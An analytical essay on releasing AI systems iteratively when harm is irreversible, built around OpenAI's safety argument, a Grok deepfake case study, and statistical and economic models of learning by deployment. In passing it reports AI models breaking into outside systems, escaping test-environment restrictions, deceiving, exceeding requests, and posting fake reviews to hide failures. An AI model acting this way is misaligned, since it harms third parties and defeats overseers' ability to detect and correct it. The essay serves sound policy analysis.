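# Releasing AI and fixing it afterwards when the harm cannot be undone

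## What releasing and fixing later can and cannot do

Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps, observing it in use, and correcting it before or while more people start using it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, treats it as a central part of its approach to safety, and much ordinary software is released in a similar way. The practice suits failures that do little harm and can be corrected. It is harder to defend when a failure injures someone for life, and harder still when that person never chose to use the system.

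In an invented case, the manager of a block of flats hands the building's maintenance to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent correctly attributes several alarms to faulty sensors. When a carbon monoxide alarm goes off one night because of a real leak, the agent attributes that to a faulty sensor too and mutes it. A woman who is staying with her brother, and has never heard of the agent, survives with permanent brain damage. The developer traces the cause within two days, retrains the agent and checks it against thousands of alarm records, and the agent never mutes a real alarm again in any building. The fix makes every later tenant safer, but the woman still cannot live alone.

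### The cycle and its terms

The developer tests the system, lets some people use it, and watches what happens through logs, complaints and news reports. When something goes wrong, staff look for the cause and make a change, and use continues or grows. Learning this way requires exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in tasks, miles or patients. Test runs also count if they affect the outside world, as they sometimes do. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discovered four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

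A fix is any change that makes a failure less likely to happen again, such as retraining, a filter, a software update or withdrawal of the system. A perfect fix prevents all new injuries from the day the developer installs it, but it does not undo earlier ones. Some of those earlier injuries fall on third parties, meaning people or organisations that neither use the system nor agreed to its use, such as the woman in the flat. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the Australian government were in a similar position when OpenAI's models hacked them in 2026. Irreversible harm is an injury to a person or the world that no later action can undo, even if someone pays compensation for it.

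### What "reversible" can mean

A developer who calls a release reversible may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: the company can withdraw it, the injuries it causes can be repaired, or the knowledge and copies it has spread can be retrieved.

An AI model is often easy to withdraw. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns. Withdrawal stops new use of a model, at least where the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it doesn't undo the harm that earlier use has caused. The woman in the flat would be no better off if the developer had responded by scrapping the maintenance agent altogether.

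Harm caused by a released model can be repaired even when the model can't be withdrawn. Suppose a small firm does its billing with a downloaded model, and nobody can recall the model's published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The model overcharges a customer by £200, and a week later the firm refunds the money with interest.

Knowledge can spread too far to contain even when the developer reacts at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got round the restrictions on its test environment and posted a new technique for training small language models to a public code site. Staff quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already read it. Six successive record entries cited it, one of them submitted by an Anthropic model. The technique was a harmless schedule for adjusting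 a network's training, but a method for breaking into a hospital's computers could have spread the same way, and closing the post would have been too late to contain it.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, sets out the company's general case for release. OpenAI now regards the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person, as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the next system will resemble the current one, and the way to make it safe is to learn from how the current one behaves in use. The company concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It used to expect AGI to arrive in a jump. In that case, developers could learn little from today's weaker systems, and the only useful preparation would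 be to rehearse by treating those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for.

OpenAI argues that testing alone is not enough because no one can foresee every problem through theory or laboratory work. Later, in 2026, its evaluations missed failures that a long-running model showed only in internal use, and the company paused access. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, chief executive Sam Altman made the same argument in November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside organisations. Altman treated the break-ins as part of the learning process and held that contact with the real world is the only known way to make the technology safe.

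OpenAI's other reason is that society needs time to adapt. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it and integrate it. This reason holds even if the developer learns nothing from a release. If a bank first faces a weak AI tool for committing fraud, it has a chance to change its procedures before a strong one arrives. A company that kept every system private until it seemed finished would give the bank no such chance, and the public would face a bigger jump in capability when the company did release. Critics of iterative deployment have to address this real disadvantage of waiting.

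OpenAI also concedes a limit, expecting that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It might then test those models in secure settings, deploy them in constrained environments, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. The concern is no longer only about future models. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that a model at this level requires stronger safeguards, and went on to release it.

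In the interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez covered, Altman argued for a rough rule of accepting bounded risks that people understand and refusing catastrophic ones. He would not accept severe limits on access in exchange for a world with no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with the technology. His rule does not distinguish reversible harm from irreversible harm. Brain damage to one visitor is bounded but irreversible, and the rule does not exclude it.

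### Brundage on the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to how the 2025 statement described the company's history with GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few sensible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, saying it feared people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder). Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model months later, and the feared effects did not occur.

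The 2025 statement attributes that caution to the old belief in a sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, who took part in the decision, denied that any of the caution rested on this belief. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, which is iterative deployment. The dispute matters because if the caution of 2019 was a mistake based on a discarded theory, then caution about the next model looks like a mistake too. Brundage saw a burden of proof emerging under which concerns are treated as alarmist and a company keeps releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

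OpenAI can answer some of this from its own texts. The same 2025 statement says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Altman has since committed the company to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which places the burden of proof roughly where Brundage wants it. Altman also accepts much of Brundage's account of the GPT-2 episode by crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, although he still calls the worry misplaced in retrospect.

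Jack Clark worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and once favoured government regulation of large models. Looking back on the release, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy now, when nobody knows how severe the effects will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). He added that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, so restrictions can also be hard to undo.

Clark's warning is a good reason not to let any imaginable danger block a release, but it does not justify the opposite rule, that only evidence of danger from actual use should block one. Where harm is irreversible, a developer that waits for such evidence is waiting for somebody to get hurt, and no fix will undo the injury. With GPT-2, the likely harm from guessing wrong was a quantity of abusive text. An agent with control over safety alarms could do more serious harm, so the good outcome in 2019 is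 little evidence that releasing such an agent would be safe.

### Mowshowitz on sudden change

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the premise that AI progress is continuous. He accepts that AI will not go from useless to all-powerful overnight, but he worries about phase changes between models, when precautions that worked before stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks several have already happened and names GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible cases. He expects the worst ones to come later, and thinks safety methods may well fail just as new capabilities make failure dangerous, because those capabilities defeat the methods.

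OpenAI stacks its safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before an accident could happen. Mowshowitz doubts that this solves the problem, because the skills that get a model past one layer mostly get it past the others, so four extra layers may be worth about one second chance. He also finds it strange that a developer who is very unsure about a deployment's safety would respond by deploying, especially when nobody can undo it.

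Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment "at the current margins", provided that developers take proper precautions and use deployment partly "to figure out when to stop". He considers GPT-2 a success because OpenAI tested the theory that the model was harmless while it could still switch the model off, and he thinks the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He suspects that OpenAI deploys mainly for business reasons and that the safety argument, for now, happens to support deployment too.

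OpenAI grants that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so the two sides disagree less about continuity than their rhetoric suggests. The argument for iterative deployment also holds when progress jumps, if the jump first appears in a setting where few people are exposed and the developer can still shut the system down. OpenAI has also shown that it can stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

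Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision to scrap the model but objected to who had made it. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors had strong incentives to release their own. So the company met Mowshowitz's condition this time, at some commercial cost, but it was free to decide otherwise.

### What has to be true

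For the argument to work, early failures must be small, visible, and informative about later ones.

Whether a failure is small depends on who is judging it. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees one muted alarm as a small failure and an easy lesson, but the woman in the flat suffers all of the harm. Even by the company's standard, the assumption that early failures will be small weakens as systems grow more capable, because a model at Astra's level could do a great deal of damage in its first failure.

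The failures must also quickly become visible to someone who can act on them. When OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks, according to Jackson, so the government could not start protecting itself. Some systems may also hide their own failures. Jackson cites simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the released version of GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. This is a concern for developers who rely on outside reports to learn what went wrong.

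What a developer learns from one failure is more likely to apply to the next if little changes between releases. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The maintenance agent's developer learned exactly how that agent misreads alarms, but a successor built with another method may misread something else.

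Even if all of this holds, it shows only that releasing now leads to less harm later. The people hurt in the meantime may still have a justified complaint. Medicine and manufacturing have faced both problems for decades, because the rarer dangers of their products appear only in wide use. Their institutions supply most of the evidence on how well correction after release works. Pharmacovigilance detects and assesses harm from medicines after they go on sale. A recall removes or corrects a product that people are already using. Staged approval lets a few people use a product first, and more people only after someone with the power to refuse wider use has reviewed the results.

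## Working out who can be hurt, and how many before a fix arrives

Before a release, a developer can list the ways the system might fail and ask, for each one, whether anyone could repair the injury, who would suffer it, and how many people one event could injure. The developer can also ask whether the failures would happen independently or all at once because every copy of the system shares the flaw.

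Who can be hurt, and how many, can vary widely within one product. If the maintenance agent orders the wrong boiler part, the manager sends it back and nobody outside the business loses anything. If the agent mutes a real carbon monoxide alarm, tenants and their visitors can be permanently injured. A leak in one flat may injure the two people asleep there, while a wrong command to a tower's ventilation could injure everyone inside.

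The last question, whether failures will happen at the same time, is easy to overlook. Identical copies of a program can easily make the same mistake in the same minute, which two human caretakers rarely do. If the agent misreads an alarm only when a particular sensor is dusty, the failures will be scattered over many months and buildings, and the developer can learn from the first few. If it misreads every alarm in the hour after the clocks go back, it will mute alarms in thousands of buildings on the same night, and the developer will hear of the flaw only after the damage is done.

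### The Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI got these answers wrong in the winter of 2025–26. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and runs an account for it on the social network X, where users can ask it to make or alter a picture and it posts the result publicly. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law, dates Grok's first image tool to August 2024, image-making through the public account to March 2025, and a better editing model to July 2025. On 23–24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit pictures they found on X, including other people's.

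Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May. The requests multiplied with the new button, and many involved children. X and xAI say they became aware of the problem on 28 December. They blamed "adversarial users" who got round the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

Three days later Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

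xAI imposed the first restrictions on 8 January, eleven days after the companies knew of the problem. It stopped Grok's account on X from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people and limited the account's image-making to paying users. On 14 January X announced that no users, including paying ones, could use the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X would also block users from generating such pictures, but only where they are illegal. xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had extended its restrictions to Grok's separate app and website the same day. But about a week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was apparently still undressing real people in pictures.

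Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had made by then vary with the method. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's pictures, checked a selection by hand, and cautiously estimated a total of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 pictures to be sexualised and extrapolated to about three million. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or roughly 23,000 when scaled up.

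The larger figure is based on a broad definition that includes swimwear. Engadget points out that the Center did not look at the users' requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. Still, the estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that a researcher, counting separately over 24 hours, found about 6,700 images an hour, or 160,000 a day. The two larger studies imply averages of about 200,000 and 270,000 a day. None of these figures shows how many people were hurt, since one person may appear in hundreds of images.

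The restrictions did protect people whom users would otherwise have targeted later. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of the Grok images it sampled around New Year. The share was close to 10% by mid-January, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

The restrictions did nothing about pictures that already existed. Users could download or repost them, and xAI cannot delete copies saved on other people's phones. Even on X, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still up on 15 January, and when X removed a post, the image stayed available to anyone who had its direct address. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on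 Grok's own platform. Stopping the spread of existing images takes separate work from stopping the generator, and that work was still unfinished across the industry in September, when Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

If xAI had asked itself the four questions before adding the button, most of the answers would have been alarming. Deleting an image repairs little of the harm, which can include blackmail, bullying and the loss of a job. The harm fell on the people in the photographs, who had not agreed to anything and in some cases had not posted the photographs themselves. One picture usually hurts one person, but many people could be hurt because every user had access to the same flawed system, and a phrase that got past the filters for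 one user worked for all of them.

xAI's own privacy assessment did foresee that someone might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation. It relied partly on limiting how many requests a person could make without logging in, and it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. What it left out, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found, was the possibility that a large number of users would do this. X's published risk reports had a similar gap. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports X had produced under EU law assessed Grok, and that X classed the spread of child abuse images on its platform as a "low risk item". The quality of X's risk assessment is also part of Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which was still open in October.

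### A formula for the number injured

When failures occur independently and at a fairly steady rate, a developer can estimate how many people the system will injure before a fix arrives. If p is the chance that one use injures somebody and E is the number of uses a day, the system injures pE people a day on average.

The developer will not hear of every injury. Let r be the share of injuries that lead to a report, and k the number of reports the developer needs before it has a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to prompt an investigation. About k/r injuries will then occur before the developer has a signal. For example, if one injury in ten leads to a report and the developer needs three reports, about thirty injuries will occur first.

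More injuries follow before the fix is in place. The last of the k reports takes L days to arrive after the injury it describes, and the fix takes another T days, during which people go on using the system. In those L + T days the system injures another pE(L + T) people. The average number injured before the fix, V, is therefore

V = k/r + pE(L + T)

This example uses invented numbers for the maintenance agent. It handles two million alarms a day, and one in a million ends in a permanent injury, so it injures two people a day. The developer needs three reports to see the pattern, but only 6% of injuries are reported, because a doctor who treats carbon monoxide poisoning has no reason to ask what software runs the building (the reported share of adverse drug reactions is similarly small). Reports arrive the same day, and the repair takes ten days. With p = 1 in a million, E = 2 million, k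 = 3, r = 0.06, L = 0 and T = 10, the formula gives 50 + 20 = 70 injuries. The table shows how that total changes if the developer limits use, gets better reports, or does both.

| Plan (all numbers invented) | Injuries before the third report | Days until the third report | Injuries during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, 6% of injuries reported | 50 | 25 | 20 | 70 |
| 1% of full use, 6% reported | 50 | 2,500 | 0.2 | about 50 |
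| Full use, all injuries reported | 3 | 1.5 | 20 | 23 |
| 1% of full use, all reported | 3 | 150 | 0.2 | about 3 |

Cutting use to 1% prevents only the 20 injuries that the agent would have caused during the repair. The developer still needs about 50 injuries to get three reports, and at that level of use they take almost seven years to occur. If every injury is reported, the developer notices the fault after 3 injuries instead of 50, but the agent still injures 20 people during the repair. A developer has to both limit use and improve reporting to keep the total number of injuries small.

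Switching the agent off as soon as the third report arrives has much the same effect as cutting use. It shortens T to almost nothing but doesn't prevent the first 50 injuries. Slow reporting adds to the total. If each report took three weeks to reach the developer, another 42 people would be injured in the meantime.

V is an average, and the actual number could be far from it because so few injuries lead to a report. The developer would get its third report within the first 20 injuries in about one case in nine, and only after more than 100 injuries in about one case in eighteen.

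The choice of k also depends on the injury. Three reports may be enough for something as distinctive as gas poisoning under a muted alarm, but three reports of headaches would mean nothing, because people get headaches in every building. For drugs, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how assessors calculate the probability that the observed cases would have occurred by chance, given how common the condition is and how many patients took the drug. They then repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, in case many went unreported. If a fault that caused headaches needed 300 reports, the developer would receive them after about 5,000 injuries.

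With Grok, nearly all the counted harm came during the repair. Grok's account posted its pictures in public, so the companies noticed the problem within five days of adding the button. The Center's estimate of three million sexualised images covers the period from 29 December, the day after they noticed, to the day of the first restrictions. That is about 270,000 images a day, including about 2,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada called the response untimely. Use also grew while the companies worked on the repair, which the formula leaves out because it treats E as fixed.

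Images made in Grok's separate app stay private unless the user shares them. When the investigators asked xAI how many harmful images the app had produced, the company said it had no reliable way to tell. So a flaw that people could quickly notice on the public account was much harder to notice in the app.

### What a period without injuries proves

A developer seldom knows p before release and may hope to learn it from a trial. But a trial in which nobody gets hurt may be only weak evidence that the system is safe.

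If each use independently has a small probability p of causing an injury, the chance of no injuries in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. So after n uses without an injury, the rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, since any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of causing at least one injury. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and drug-safety staff use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a reaction that never appeared in trials.

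The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles without a death, or about 275 million. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites this figure from the RAND report. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, they would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

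Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale. Safety engineers already knew about this problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that the report ignored two aerospace papers that had addressed a similar problem almost 25 years earlier.

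The same arithmetic applies to a small first stage, a period of limited exposure after which the developer decides whether to widen use, hold it or stop. Suppose the maintenance agent's developer allows 1% of full use for 30 days. The agent handles 600,000 alarms and, at the invented rate of one injury per million, injures 0.6 people on average. The chance that it injures nobody is e^(−0.6), or 55%. If that happens, the developer widens use of a system that will injure an average of two people a day at full use.

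By the rule of three, an injury rate of up to five per million uses is still plausible after 600,000 uses without an injury. That rate would mean ten injuries a day at full use. This assumes that the developer heard of every injury. If only 6% of injuries are reported, a month without reports is compatible with a rate of up to about 83 per million, or 167 injuries a day.

To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million uses without an injury. That takes 150 days at 1% of full use, or a day and a half at full use. If the true rate is one in a million, those three million uses will injure three people on average at either pace.

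A large total can also include few relevant cases. The rule applies to subgroups too. If only 3,000 of the 600,000 alarms were for carbon monoxide, an injury rate of up to one in a thousand remains plausible for those alarms, even after a stage without injuries. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied and for how long. A developer that reports no harm in a trial of an AI system should be able to answer the same questions.

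A quiet stage still has some value. Another engineer in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion objected that the RAND calculation is based only on the miles a car has driven without an accident. Nobody builds such a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Likewise, the agent's developer may have checked it against thousands of old alarm records before release. A quiet month adds something to that evidence, but it cannot make up for earlier evidence that is thin.

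### Where the estimate fails

The formula is meant for accidents that are fairly frequent and hurt a few people at a time. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that one use in a hundred billion injures 100,000 people. At two million uses a day, the average is still two injuries a day, the same as for the muted alarms. But the event happens only about once in 137 years, so no stage of realistic length would give any warning, and a developer who waits for three reports would act only after three such disasters. Because the average is the same in both cases, a developer should estimate the worst single event separately.

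A shared flaw that appears only under certain conditions causes similar trouble, even when each accident is small. If the agent fails only when the clocks go back, a 30-day stage in June will not reveal the flaw, however many alarms the agent handles.

Both the formula and the rule of three also assume that the system stays the same. The engineer who criticised the RAND calculation noted that past driving counts in full only if nothing changes, and even in that best case, many safety claims look far too optimistic. Every retraining therefore weakens the earlier record, and the paperwork can also become outdated. X's privacy assessment covered the image model that Grok received in December 2024, and X did not update it for the July 2025 model until March 2026, after the scandal.

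Adversaries make p unstable. A trial with 600,000 honest users reveals little about what will happen once people look for a phrase that gets past the filter. When someone finds one and shares it, the rate of harm per use and the number of uses can rise together, as they seem to have done with Grok. A fix may last only until someone finds another phrase. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards, but found that the companies had still not shown that these worked.

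For some injuries, nobody can put a useful upper limit on p. If a harm takes five years to appear, a 30-day trial contains no relevant observations, so there is no n to use in the rule of three. The developer can still apply the formula with the highest rate it has no good reason to exclude. If the resulting number of injuries is unacceptable, the developer needs other evidence of safety before release, because an absence of reports does not show that the system is safe.

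## Deciding whether to learn by releasing or by waiting

A developer who doesn't know how harmful a system is can release it and watch what happens, or hold it back and learn from tests, research and other people's experience. Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI, starting with decisions about roads and land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that when a decision is irreversible and more information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument for a tract of land that can be developed now, developed later or preserved.

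In an invented example, developing the land now earns 3 in the first period. In the second period, developed land will be worth either 10 more or 8 less than preserved land, with equal probability, and the owner will find out which just before that period begins. An owner who develops now can expect 3 plus the average of 10 and −8, or 4 in total. An owner who waits earns nothing at first and then develops only if the news is good. That is worth half of 10, or 5, on average, so waiting is better.

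The owner could easily get this wrong by replacing the uncertain future with its average. Developed land will be worth 1 more than preserved land on average, so waiting seems to be worth only 1, and the owner builds. The difference between 5 and 1 is the option value. If B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for the average over what might happen, then

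option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The option value of waiting is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices more often than they should. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done so.

Waiting has option value only if it brings information. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the landowner could learn what developed land is worth only by building on it, waiting would be worth 1 and building 4, so the owner should build. Two recent models of AI adoption lead to opposite advice, largely because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from.

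### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will arrive at some unknown time, and from then on the technology will do more harm than good wherever people use it. Some sectors can go back to the old technology at once, but others are stuck with the new one. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

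Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. Let μ be the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. Until a disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain today is greater than the loss it risks by getting stuck. In symbols, with the paper's notation slightly changed, the condition is

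aN − O > μλη [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − a)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the current qualities of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and a measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is today's gain. On the right, μλ is the rate at which people should currently expect a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the present value, at discount rate ρ, of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage, h, exceeds its output. A private firm that bears only part of the damage puts a smaller h into the same condition and adopts too soon.

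Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% initial chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance of getting stuck is 50%, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
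|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology gets a slightly earlier start but takes much longer to spread. This is partly because damage grows with the technology's abilities, so the damage in a stuck sector is greater. Also, when future benefits are growing quickly, the benefits lost to a few years' delay are small by comparison. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), calls the result paradoxical and limits it to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damage stays fixed while the technology improves, faster growth instead calls for faster adoption.

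Proportional damage seems the better assumption when the danger from AI is misuse, since a better hacking tool does more harm. It fits the muted carbon monoxide alarm less well, because a more capable maintenance agent that mutes the alarm injures the visitor no more severely than a less capable one.

The more questionable assumption is that learning doesn't depend on use. In the model, with 2.6% growth, no sector should use the technology for the first 18 years or so, yet the probability of danger falls from 20% to about 9% in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but concede that early adoption may in practice help people learn, or add to the risk.

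Their defence is reasonable for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory, or that show up in weaker systems already on sale. But suppose the maintenance agent misreads alarms only in the hour after the clocks go back. If nobody thinks to test that hour, nobody will discover the flaw by keeping the agent in storage for 18 years.

### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that harm shows only through use. In each of two periods, a planner chooses a share of full adoption, x, between 0 and 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case it also does damage d, which is greater than b. If it is harmful, the planner gets a signal of this in the first period with probability x, so half of full adoption gives a 50% chance of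 finding out. The planner values second-period results at δ times first-period ones.

Suppose the planner releases the technology to everyone at once. The first period is worth b − μd on average. By its end the planner knows for certain whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. If it is safe, which has probability 1 − μ, use continues and brings b. The total is

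b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.32. Without learning, the planner should release the technology only when b is greater than μd, which here means a probability of harm below 0.20. So when the probability is between 20% and 32%, the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful.

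The January 2024 draft of the paper mistakenly has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 0.46. At a 45% probability of harm, just below that threshold, the draft's own payoff formula gives full release a loss of about three-quarters of a unit. The error doesn't affect the direction of the argument. In the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

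Gans also considers irreversible adoption, where use in the second period can't fall below its first-period level. The chance to learn then makes an optimistic planner adopt less at first, and can make a pessimistic one adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 15% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 73% of full use. At 22%, the planner wouldn't adopt if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 44%. At 30%, the planner shouldn't start at all.

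*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore be able to name the tests or studies that will be done in the meantime. Gans accepts that such "lab learning" works for medicines and building codes, but he expects it to miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour around a new technology, as students might when AI can write their essays.

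Recent experience with AI supports both models in part. OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's failures only by using it, but learned enough about GPT-6.1 Astra to cancel it before release. Developers sometimes already have the evidence, and xAI could have learned what people would do with Grok's editing button by reading its own logs.

### The size of a first step

In Gans's model, a small trial is never the best choice when adoption is reversible. Suppose a planner puts the probability of harm at 30% and releases the technology at 5% of full use. If the technology is harmful, the trial has only a 5% chance of revealing it. If no harm is detected, the planner's estimate falls only to about 29%, which is too little to justify expanding the release. The trial would have to reach about 42% of full use before finding no harm would justify expansion, and at that level full release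 is better still.

This follows from the assumption that the chance of a signal equals the share of adoption, and for many harms that is too pessimistic about small trials. If full release of a harmful system would produce a hundred clear signs of harm, then 5% of full use should produce about five, and the planner may need only one. The following calculation, which is not Gans's, keeps the rest of his reversible model but sets the chance of a signal at 1 − exp(−kx). Here k is the number of clear signs that full release of a harmful system would produce in the first period (in the earlier formula, k stood for the number of reports a developer needs). If the planner widens use to everyone after a trial without a signal, the payoff is

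V(x) = x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μ)b − μ(d − b)exp(−kx)]

The first term is the expected result of the trial itself. The rest is the second period: the benefit of a safe system in full use, minus the loss if a harmful one got through the trial unnoticed. For μ = 0.3 and k = 100, with b, d and δ as before, this becomes

V(x) = 0.63 − 0.5x − 1.08 exp(−100x)

The best trial size is where the expected loss from slightly more use equals the value of the extra information, so 108 exp(−100x) = 0.5 and x = ln(216)/100, or about 5.4% of full use. This trial is worth 0.60, compared with 0.13 for full release. It fails to detect a harmful system 1 time in 216, and its expected first-period loss is 0.03, compared with 0.5 for full release.

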